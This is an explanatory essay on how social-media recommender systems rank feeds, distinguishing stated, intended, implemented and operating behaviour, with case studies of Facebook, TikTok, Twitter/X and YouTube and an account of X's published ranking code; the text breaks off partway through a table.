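# Stated and actual behaviour of content-recommendation systems, and what outside auditors can see

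## How a recommended feed is produced, and three levels of its behaviour

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how that user will react to each. Recommender systems fill the home feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, choose the next video on YouTube, and arrange the films, songs and products on streaming services and in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, so its operator has far more freedom over what to show.

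Operators describe these systems in help pages, engineering blogs and the disclosures that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. These descriptions are harder to check than they look, because a sentence like "the feed favours posts from friends" can mean that the company intended this, that the software contains a rule for it, or that friends' posts actually take up more of people's feeds. Any one of these can be true without the others. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a feed is produced.

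### One feed request

The details of each platform's system are proprietary, but the designs are similar. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the common pattern, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A pipeline starts with everything on the platform and narrows it in stages to the handful of items on the screen. Platforms do this because they lack the computing power to examine every item closely while the user waits. Instagram's Explore page alone draws on billions of posts.

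Automated moderation usually comes first and removes items that break the platform's policies, or flags them so that a later stage can rank them lower. The software then collects candidates, which are items retrieved for possible display before ranking and filtering. They include recent posts by accounts the user follows, posts that are popular locally, and posts that resemble ones the user liked before. Meta (2023) describes one retrieval technique, the "Two Towers" model, in an engineering post about Explore. One neural network turns what the platform knows about the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. Training makes a user's list more similar to the lists of posts that user engages with. The platform can compute the post lists ahead of time, so when a request arrives it only has to compute the user's list and look up the nearest posts. Keeping the networks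 separate makes this fast, but it prevents either from using information about the user and post as a pair, such as how the user has interacted with the post's author in the past. Meta says this kind of information is usually the most powerful.

Retrieval is therefore crude, but a post that it misses cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number of candidates for X's "For You" timeline at about 1,700.

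Next, a machine-learning model estimates for each candidate the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. The platform trains the model on past behaviour, and the training rewards only accurate prediction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the logic to what similar users did when they saw similar posts. The probabilities are mostly small. Narayanan notes that on most platforms users engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. Explore makes its predictions in two passes to save computation. A light model predicts which of thousands of candidates a heavier model would rank highest, and the heavier model then evaluates only the top 100.

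A list of probabilities is not yet an order. To get one, the system multiplies each predicted reaction by a number, its ranking weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

or, for user *u*, item *i* and reactions *k*, score(*u*, *i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *p*ₖ(*u*, *i*). Weights can be negative, for reactions such as "see fewer posts like this". The weighted sum is typical without being universal. Instagram (2020) described a log-linear version for suggesting posts from unfamiliar accounts, in which the probabilities multiply instead of adding up, and many systems put in further terms, for instance a penalty for items that look like low-quality news.

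In an invented example, two posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed. Post A is a cousin's holiday photo, and Post B is a political argument. A like has a weight of 1, a "see less" has a weight of −20, and a reply has a weight of either 10 or 15.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(see less) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18 | 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.23 |
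| Post B, political argument | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.04 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.29 |

Raising the reply weight from 10 to 15 moves the argument above the photo, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. The order flips at exactly 12.

Systems commonly adjust the scores afterwards, for example by multiplying those of posts from accounts the user does not follow by some factor below one. If post B comes from such an account and the factor is 0.75, its score falls from 0.29 to about 0.22 and the photo ranks first again. Filters then remove posts that the user has already seen or that a classifier has flagged as unsafe, and a re-ranking step adds variety, such as by separating two posts from the same author. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that this variety can reduce engagement somewhat in the short term and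 protect it in the long term. The sequence varies by platform. X filters both before and after ranking, and other platforms merge neighbouring stages.

Platforms add advertisements to the feed last, and usually choose them with a different recommender. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, note that the systems for content and for ads often pursue different objectives. The ad system can be just as elaborate. Meta (2026) reports that since late 2025 Instagram has ranked ads with a model on the scale of a large language model, which raised ad conversions by 3% among the users it targeted. Even a complete and correct description of how a platform ranks posts can therefore leave out part of what people see in their feeds.

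### Why "the algorithm" differs between users and between days

The reply weight was fixed in the example, but on a working platform it is usually a feature switch. A feature switch is a configuration value, stored outside the code, that turns a component on or off or sets its strength, sometimes only for some users. The code contains a default value, which the production system can override at any time without a code change. Meta says Explore alone has "literally hundreds" of such tunable values, including the weights in the scoring formula and the number of items each retrieval source may contribute.

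Platforms change these values largely through A/B tests, randomised experiments in which different users get different versions of the system. Two users may have reply weights of 10 and 15 without knowing it. Platforms run these tests constantly. According to Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025), Instagram runs more than 1,000 machine-learning models, partly because every ranked surface (feed, stories, comments, notifications) has several stages, with experiments running in each. Engineers launch more than ten new models a week. Before Meta built a central registry, it had lost track of its models in production because product teams kept separate records, if they kept any.

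The models also change between launches. Explore's neural networks can retrain every hour on recent user behaviour. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) cites industry findings that even a five-minute delay in updating measurably reduces performance. The paper calculates that copying a 200-terabyte model over a common type of data-centre network takes more than four hours, so some operators send only the most important parameters and leave the rest for later.

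Retraining creates a feedback loop because the model learns from users' reactions to the feed it helped produce. Suppose that people tire of the argument in post B and the model's estimate of a reply drops from 0.03 to 0.025. At a reply weight of 15, the post now scores 0.215, below the photo's 0.23, so the two switch places again, this time without any decision by an engineer.

### Intended, implemented and operating behaviour

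A system built this way has three levels of behaviour. Intended behaviour is what the operator meant the system to do, as defined by the operator's goals, rules and chosen measures of success. Implemented behaviour is what the deployed code, configuration and trained models specify at a given moment. Operating behaviour is what the deployed system actually does over time as it serves real content to real users and is retrained.

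Stated behaviour is what the operator tells users, regulators or the public about any of these levels, and it may be true or false. One short text can include claims about all three. In its public description of the *Instagram Feed AI system*, Meta writes that a lightweight model selects approximately 700 posts and that the system then scores about 500. These are claims about implementation, which anyone with the running code and its settings could check. Meta adds that the system "tries to ensure" a balanced mix of content types. That is closer to a statement of intent, which even a very lopsided sample of feeds could not quite refute. If Meta had written that users get a balanced mix, that would be a claim about operation, which feeds could refute.

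Each level calls for different evidence. The natural sources for intentions are design documents, launch decisions, internal messages and testimony from the people involved. The code is a poor substitute. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) identifies three points at which a goal can enter a recommender. Engineers can build it into the training objective, or apply it at serving time by adding, removing or moving items. They can also apply it when deciding what to launch, by tracking a measure such as the prevalence of clickbait and preferring to ship changes that improve it. A launch criterion may shape a system for years without appearing in the deployed code.

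There is also not always a clear intention behind a system's behaviour. Stray and his co-authors remark that even designers are often unsure which values their metrics represent. In the automated tuning method Meta describes for Explore, engineers name the parameters to tune, a goal metric and limits on how far other metrics may fall. An optimisation procedure then finds the parameter values, sometimes over more than a month of live trials. A reply weight of 15 might then be a value that nobody chose, even though the company intended to improve the goal metric.

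To support a claim about implementation, an auditor needs the running code, the value of every relevant switch for the user's experiment group, the trained models, and some assurance that the platform actually uses all of these to serve the feed. Published source code is only part of this evidence. Bekavac and Mayer, who traced X's 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its inputs, write that they cannot say which code paths are active in production or which settings differ from their defaults.

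Measuring operating behaviour requires records of what people saw, from enough users and over a long enough time. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence's *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, sorts the methods into observation, experiment and self-report. Observation includes, for example, a platform measuring what share of all views goes to content that breaks its rules. Self-report uses surveys and diaries to record what users noticed. Neither by itself shows that the recommender caused anything, since users also search, follow and click on their own initiative. An A/B experiment gives much stronger evidence of cause, provided it compares the system with a sensible alternative. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which is not neutral because it favours people who post often and people in nearby time zones.

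Experiments also have limits. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a test of a few weeks would have shown the opposite of the long-term effect. A/B tests also assume that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users have. Narayanan argues that this assumption fails completely for harms to a whole society, such as damage to democratic institutions, because people in the control group live in the same society as everyone else.

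### Neighbouring distinctions

The division into three levels is a working tool, and other fields draw similar distinctions in somewhat different places. Philosophers of technology distinguish intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are the designers' aims and realised values are what comes about in use, so these two roughly match intended and operating behaviour. Embodied values differ from implemented behaviour because, on this account, an artefact embodies a value only if its designers built it for that value and its design makes proper use serve that value. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety from flooding. A bug that buries every post in Polish embodies no value, since nobody designed the feed for that purpose, but it is still part of the implemented behaviour, and an auditor would want to find it.

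The philosophical version is still useful for interpreting single incidents. One crash does not show that a self-driving car has an unsafe design, because exceptional circumstances or misuse may have caused it. For the same reason, one user's dreadful week on a video app is weak evidence about the recommender. The distinction also matters in practice because the remedy depends on where the failure lies. If the design is sound but the use has gone wrong, changing the use may be enough. If the design never matched the aim, engineers have to change the design. If nobody had thought of the harm, the aims need revision.

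In *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) propose three layers for studying YouTube from outside. Ambient technical knowledge is the methods and habits of thought that engineers bring to their work, such as the assumption, built into recommenders since the 1990s, that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Local design conditions are the business model, the legal pressures and the company's own technical choices. Materialised values are what the system favours and discourages through its interface and outputs. These layers help explain why a system is the way it is, and the first two concern what shapes its designers' intentions. A YouTube engineer, for example, may have learned as a student to treat past behaviour as a guide to future wishes, without ever deciding to do so. Materialised values include both what the software specifies and what it does in use,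 which an auditor needs to distinguish. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno also argue that even with the source code and the trained models, much would remain to explain, including the reasons for design decisions and the properties that emerge only in use, which is a reason not to treat access to code as the main goal.

The most similar distinction comes from auditing. An auditor asks whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would achieve its purpose if it worked as described, and separately whether it operated effectively, meaning that it did work that way throughout the period. Both questions come up in audits of feed controls under the DSA. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how the accounting firm EY checked that users can choose how a platform recommends content to them. For YouTube, the auditors inspected recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that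 the choice had an effect. For Facebook and Instagram, they established that the option was available and easy to reach. The paper argues that the audits overlooked how users actually experience these controls.

The auditing analogy fails here. An auditor can test a control against its stated purpose, but much of what a feed does over time, such as which kinds of author gain an audience, does not correspond to any control.

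### Hard cases

Learned parameters are the hardest to place. The definitions put them under implementation because, at any given moment, they are fixed numbers that help determine a post's score, as a hand-set weight does. There is a case for the operating level too, since no engineer writes them and they are learned from the behaviour of millions of users. A rough test is whether someone with a complete copy of the system and the inputs to a single request could compute the result without knowing what users will do next. If so, whatever produced the result is part of the implementation. The hourly succession of models, each trained on reactions to the one before, is operating behaviour.

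A system can therefore implement something that nobody intended and that appears nowhere in its code. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the service showed them film thumbnails with minor Black characters, apparently chosen by race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan points out that they could both be right, because a model that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race on its own. Testing the trained model might have revealed this, even though the code contained no such category. Any finding about implementation also needs a date, because some models take in partial updates every few minutes and each version exists only briefly. Even the operator may hold no single complete copy, since the version in training runs ahead of the version in service.

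Code that is present but never runs does not affect anyone's feed, so it is a capability of the system and not part of its behaviour. However, a component that is off by default in the code may be switched on in production, either for everyone or for, say, 2% of users. Implemented behaviour can therefore differ between experiment groups and over time, and a claim that "the algorithm boosts" something needs to specify which users are affected. Some defaults cannot plausibly describe the running system. In X's 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, which would give every post the same score.

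Two other situations resemble a switched-off component. First, code may remain in place only because nobody deleted it, though no running part of the system still calls it. Bekavac and Mayer found enough of this code in X's release to warn that auditors who don't check for it will report mechanisms the platform has abandoned. Second, a component may run without affecting the feed, for instance if it labels each post and the system counts the labels but doesn't use them in ranking. Whether the labels have an effect elsewhere depends on what other services do with the counts, which an auditor cannot determine from the recommender's code.

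A rule can also work as written and have an effect nobody foresaw. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing more from friends and family and less from brands and media. Narayanan reconstructed the formula from the company's public statements and from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. It was a weighted sum like the one described above, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster, and a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. As far as anyone knows, the software computed this correctly. But posts that provoked outrage reached more people, and by 2019 Facebook had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

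On the definitions used here, the implementation matched the intention reasonably well, and the gap was between implementation and operation. Users' taste for quarrels contributed to it, as did publishers with an interest in feeding that taste. A former social media producer at Fox News described deliberately posting divisive content to draw comments. Some would call a rule with such predictable results a bad implementation of the aim, which is a fair criticism of the engineers. Even so, the outrage is visible only in how people use the site, because the table of weights shows just the number 30.

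Facebook knew of the effect from 2019 but kept the high weight on reshares until 2020. Keeping a rule while knowing its effect is not quite the same as aiming for that effect, so the outrage would still count as operating behaviour under the definitions. But once Facebook knew, repeating the original aim in public would be misleading, even if the aim were sincere. Facebook eventually cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 and left the weight of a comment high. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, by rewarding posts that start arguments in the comments, but adds that outsiders cannot know without more internal documents.

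## Documented gaps between what platforms said and what their feeds did

Facebook's 2018 change is also the best-documented case of a company's public account differing from its private one, because outsiders can now read both the announcement and extracts from internal memos about the results. Most other cases rest on less evidence, such as a single leaked incident report, anonymous sources, or experiments by people with no access to the company.

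### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook announced the change in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, its head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), wrote that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, such as a friend's request for advice, and show these higher. Posts that goaded people into commenting would not count as meaningful, and Facebook would continue to demote them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice because people would spend less time on Facebook, though they would get more out of it.

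*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article from that September describing internal documents about the change, reports a second, less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee gave both reasons: an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and a business interest in keeping them. The two motives are compatible, but a reader of Zuckerberg's post would have thought that Facebook was giving up engagement for the sake of well-being, when it wanted more engagement of a certain kind. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, recalls hearing a third purpose at a meeting with Facebook executives in June 2018, which was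 to limit what the company considered misinformation.

In some respects the feed did what Facebook had announced. Time spent on Facebook fell, and so did the traffic it sent to many publishers. Tests in August 2018 also showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

The trouble came from how Facebook measured meaningful interactions. A like earned one point, while only a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Reshares without text earned five, as did all emoji reactions, including the angry face. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took any emoji reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would show. The point system, as reported, did not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones.

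That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were spreading while others had trouble breaking through. His staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Both BuzzFeed and the party had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13% and a party would rather not take responsibility for its attacks. But Facebook's own evidence supported their complaints. This included its researchers' findings about viral posts and repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, in which many users said their feeds had got worse.

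The closest thing to causal evidence came from tests on one component, which Facebook called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This launch criterion is better evidence of what Facebook intended by 2020 than its 2018 announcement is.

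Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, though the charge in the memos was much smaller. The fuller statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* restated the original aim of encouraging conversations between family and friends. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with it. The company had already begun to change course by then, announcing in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The memos are evidence about the formula used from 2018 to 2020, not about Facebook's present feed.

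### A demotion rule that failed

Facebook ranks some posts lower instead of removing them, and in September 2021 it published a general list of what it demotes. The following month its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed.

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) cites an internal report that Facebook's system had distributed posts it was supposed to suppress, from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Unable to find the cause, engineers watched the surge subside after a few weeks and then return several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

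The most quoted figure is that the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". The share of views that actually contained harmful content may have been smaller, and is not in the public record.

Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. Its spokesman said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small and temporary increases in internal metrics, and that the fault had not affected the deletion of posts. He said the report had "vastly overstated what this bug was" (The Jakarta Post, 2022). The two descriptions may be compatible, because a 30% rise for one class of accounts can have little effect on a long-run average over everything on Facebook. Still, the engineers had called it a "massive ranking failure" and given it the second-highest level of severity. An outsider would need the internal metrics to decide who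 was right.

In this case, Facebook's list of demotions may have been an honest statement of its intentions, which its software then failed to carry out. According to the internal documents, the fault entered the system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Someone reading the code in 2020 might have found a defect that no sample of feeds would have revealed. In November 2021, a sample of feeds might have shown the extra misinformation, but could hardly have distinguished a software fault from a busy month for false news. Facebook's engineers had access to both the code and the feed data, and still needed five months to fix the problem.

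### Promotion by hand at TikTok and Twitter

TikTok presents its For You feed as a product of the user's own behaviour. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that TikTok's documentation told users in 2020 that the best way to curate the feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app". In January 2023 Forbes reported that employees could also push chosen videos into people's feeds to raise the videos' view counts, a practice they called heating. eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* names the source as an internal document, the "MINT Heating Playbook", and suggests that TikTok might label heated videos, as platforms do with sponsored ones.

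TikTok replied that only a few people, based in the US, could approve videos for promotion there, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. It is unclear what this figure counts. If it is a share of everything that appears in feeds, someone who watches 200 videos a day would see a heated one about every 250 days. If it is a share of distinct videos, it is a poor measure of exposure, because heating a video is meant to make more people see it.

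In July 2024, the US Justice Department cited heating in a brief defending the law that threatened TikTok with a ban. Fortune (2024) reports that the department gave the practice as a reason to think the danger of covert manipulation by China was "more than theoretical". The ability of TikTok staff to promote a video by hand is good evidence that someone could do so for political reasons, but not that anyone did.

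The Twitter case concerns one author, Elon Musk, who was then the company's chief executive. In February 2023 his post about the Super Bowl drew less engagement than one by President Biden. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* relied on documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. At 2:36 on the Monday morning, Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". By later that day, in Platformer's account as Fortune (2023) quotes it, the system was boosting Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. If such a factor multiplied the score of post B in the earlier example, it would raise it from 0.14 to 140, against 0.18 for the holiday photo, and the predictions about what a given user wants would hardly affect the ranking.

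Users complained of seeing little but Musk. Platformer reported that Twitter then reduced the factor without removing it. Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* reproduces his fuller answer, that a review of his likes and views over six months, especially relative to his followers, showed the claim to be false, though there had briefly been a bug. Six months of figures are a poor test of a boost that had reportedly begun that same week. But either a bug or a deliberate multiplier would produce a flood of Musk's posts, so the users' complaints don't show which was responsible. Platformer's version is more detailed and is supported by documents, but the public has not been able to check those as it can check Facebook's memos. The company, now X, has since published parts of its ranking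 code.

If the reports are right, both systems did what someone at the company wanted, but the public descriptions of them were incomplete or, in Musk's case, false.

### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube tells users that they can manage their recommendations with its feedback tools. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested four of these tools in an experiment published in September 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The button looked the same to all of them, but random assignment determined whether it sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from their watch history. For the control group it sent nothing. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147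 rejected at least one video.

Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs by hand. Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates for each group, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented.

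| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The 39% is a share of pairs, though Tubefilter took it for the share of participants who received bad recommendations. For most of the study, Mozilla used a model to pick pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity, so similar pairs were far more common in the sample than on YouTube at large. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad. The groups can still be compared with each other, but the 39% does not mean that over a third of YouTube's recommendations resemble something the user has rejected.

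YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers. On that view, the controls are working properly when someone rejects one clip about a war and is offered another. Mozilla concedes that pressing a button once should perhaps not suppress a whole topic. The "dislike" and "not interested" buttons may therefore work roughly as YouTube intended, and much of the gap may be between that intention and what users think the labels mean.

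This defence is weaker for "Don't recommend channel", because a plain reading of the label implies no more recommendations from that channel. Among people whose button sent the instruction, about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, even within the first week, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. The instruction therefore worked most of the time, but not always. Mozilla could not rule out that some participants had gone back to the channel on their own, for instance through a search, but it doubted that this explained every case.

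A 2026 test of TikTok's "Not interested" button gives a more favourable picture of the button than the test's publicity suggests. TikTok says users can press the button to signal that they no longer want to see specific content. Kaplan and his colleagues at Northeastern University tested it with sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers run to observe what a platform recommends. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then replayed that data for new accounts. The copies therefore began with the same viewing history, so the researchers could treat them differently and compare the results. In a check beforehand, the feeds of four copies were statistically indistinguishable from the original account's feed.

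TikTok's "Not interested" button had a large effect in the first trial, which used copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching such videos, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that pressed the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the figure for an account with no interest in cooking. The team then ran the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and the button did significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs. The test was demanding because the accounts watched each unwanted video before rejecting it, so TikTok received a sign of interest as well as a rejection.

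In the last phase, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching videos on the topic, while others carried on as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a run as a "relapse" if the returning account then saw significantly more of the topic. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, this happened in all five cooking runs, four of the fitness runs and two of the betting runs. It happened less often among accounts that had used "Not interested". Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reported that rejected topics may return within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. The experiment did not quite show that, because the returning accounts were also watching the topic again, which a recommender could reasonably treat as a change of mind. Testing whether the button's effect fades on its own would require accounts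 that stop pressing it and merely skip.

Piotr Sapiezynski, a co-author of the study, argues that a button that does not work as described is a dark pattern and breaches the DSA. TikTok had not responded when the university published its article. The results support a narrower complaint, that the button is hard to find, behind a long press or in the share menu, and that in a third of the runs it worked no better than swiping past the video.

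### Explanations that could not be true

TikTok also gives reasons for recommending particular videos. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock puppets to collect these explanations and compared them with what each account had done. According to the summary in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), some accounts liked, shared or followed, while others did not engage at all. Some of the reasons were generic and always present, such as "This video is popular in your country". Others were specific and wrong. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything. Later papers, including *Beyond the Checkbox*, cite the figure as if it covered several accounts.

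This result is unusually clear because the explanation was a claim about the user's own past, which the researchers had on record. They could refute it without knowing how TikTok ranks videos, but they could not tell why it was wrong. The ranking model may have used some signal about comments, perhaps from similar users, which the explanation then described badly. Or a separate program may choose plausible reasons from a list, with no connection to the ranking. The user would see the same explanation in either case.

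The error matters in practice because auditors sometimes use platforms' own explanations as evidence, which makes the audit circular, as *Beyond the Checkbox* points out. The 34% figure may hold only for the period when it was measured. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long.

### How the gaps came to light

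| Case | Levels that differed | How it became known | What an outsider could have found alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 change | Stated and intended; intended and operating | Leaked documents | More divisive posts, but not the motive or the cause |
| Facebook's demotion fault | Intended and implemented | Leaked incident report | At most, a surge of misinformation |
| TikTok's heating | Stated and implemented | Press report on an internal document | Almost nothing |
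| Boost to Musk's posts | Stated and implemented, if the report is right | Insiders and documents | A sudden flood of Musk's posts |
| YouTube's buttons | Stated and operating | Outside experiment | The size of the effect |
| TikTok's "Not interested" | Stated and operating | Outside experiment | The size of the effect |
| TikTok's explanations | Stated and implemented | Outside test | That they were false, but not why |

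Outsiders noticed the effects of Facebook's change long before the leak. In March 2019, two and a half years before the Journal's article, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* reported an analysis by NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. NewsWhip found that articles on divisive topics had gained ground and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. But it could only compare the feed before and after the change, and the news and the publishers had also changed over that period. It could not know that Facebook's own data scientists were reaching similar conclusions. As late as July 2021, Stray and colleagues observed that Facebook had published no information about the outcome of the change. The company had been surveying users about the quality of their feeds since the summer of 2018.

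The outside tests succeeded where the platform had made a promise about individual accounts. A researcher can press a button on a thousand accounts, or never comment from them, and check whether the feed or the explanation matches what the accounts did. Outsiders cannot detect heating this way. Someone who sees a video with ten million views cannot tell whether an employee boosted it, and more test accounts would not help without a list of heated videos to compare against. A large enough panel of users could have measured the surge in Musk's posts precisely, since everyone knew which author to look for, but it could not have shown whether a bug or an order caused the surge.

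Litigation contributed little in these cases. The Justice Department's brief gave heating a legal significance, but Forbes had reported the practice eighteen months earlier.

These seven cases are also a poor guide to how common such gaps are. Facebook appears twice partly because its employees write long memos, some of which leaked. TikTok's buttons and explanations appear because researchers found ways to automate tests of them. A platform with discreet staff and an app that is hard to automate could have equally wide gaps without appearing in the table.

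## What published source code reveals: X's releases from 2023 to 2026

None of these cases involved reading a platform's software, but anyone can read at least part of X's. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The release was more detailed than any before it from a platform of that size, and the company has released more code since. Code is the most direct evidence of implemented behaviour that outsiders can get without an inside source. But X's releases differ greatly in what they contain, and press reports often fail to distinguish between them.

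### Two repositories

The code is in two public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The older one is twitter/the-algorithm. The other, xai-org/x-algorithm, is a rewrite that X first published in January 2026.

| Date | Repository | What X published | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | twitter/the-algorithm | Services that fetch, rank and filter posts, with weights in a companion repository | Trained models and their inputs |
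| July 2023 | twitter/the-algorithm | An update, including a boost for creators who sell subscriptions | The same |
| September 2025 | twitter/the-algorithm | 65,319 new lines, many connecting the feed to X's language model, Grok | Trained models, production settings, Grok's prompts |
| January 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A rewrite of just under 10,000 lines | Trained model, ranking weights |
| May 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A small trained model, a labelling service, code for placing ads | Full-size model, ranking weights |
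| August 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | Ranking weights, filters, training code | Full-size model, prompts, ad auction |
| Autumn 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | Frequent updates, some with new weights | At least one switch in the ranking |

Elon Musk said the first release would let any interested person work out, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release "highly redacted, incomplete" but saw no sign that the code was inauthentic. Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023) quotes a harsher critic, who called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

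The most quoted numbers came from the companion repository, whose formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author was expected to respond to the reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that Twitter soon changed the file containing the formula, and warns that a table of weights is useful only while the company keeps it current. Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that the repository would reflect substantial improvements, but the repository then had two substantive updates in two and a half years. Social Media Today later wrote, incorrectly, that X never updated the code.

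PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes for developers. X released the rewritten code on 20 January. The next update listed in the repository's README (its introductory file) is dated 15 May.

Musk also said that the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. If that is right, the system described by the September 2025 code was replaced about two months later. But X's help pages still referred to the older repository in 2026, which is one reason Bekavac and Mayer chose it for the most thorough outside examination of any of the releases.

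### Reading the code backwards

The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it would take a very long time and would not reveal the weights, thresholds and prompts, which are missing from the repository. Bekavac and Mayer therefore start at the finished timeline and work back towards its sources.

They begin by listing the components that X's help pages and staff posts describe as live or new, such as the Grok integration and the verification tiers. They use these statements only to decide where to look, and base every finding about the code on the code itself. They then open the part of the software that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each component on the list. Before analysing a component, they check whether the pipeline that serves the feed can reach it, and set it aside if not. For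 each remaining component, they trace every signal it uses upstream until the trail ends inside the repository or leaves it. They record where any trail leaves the release and put the component into one of four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
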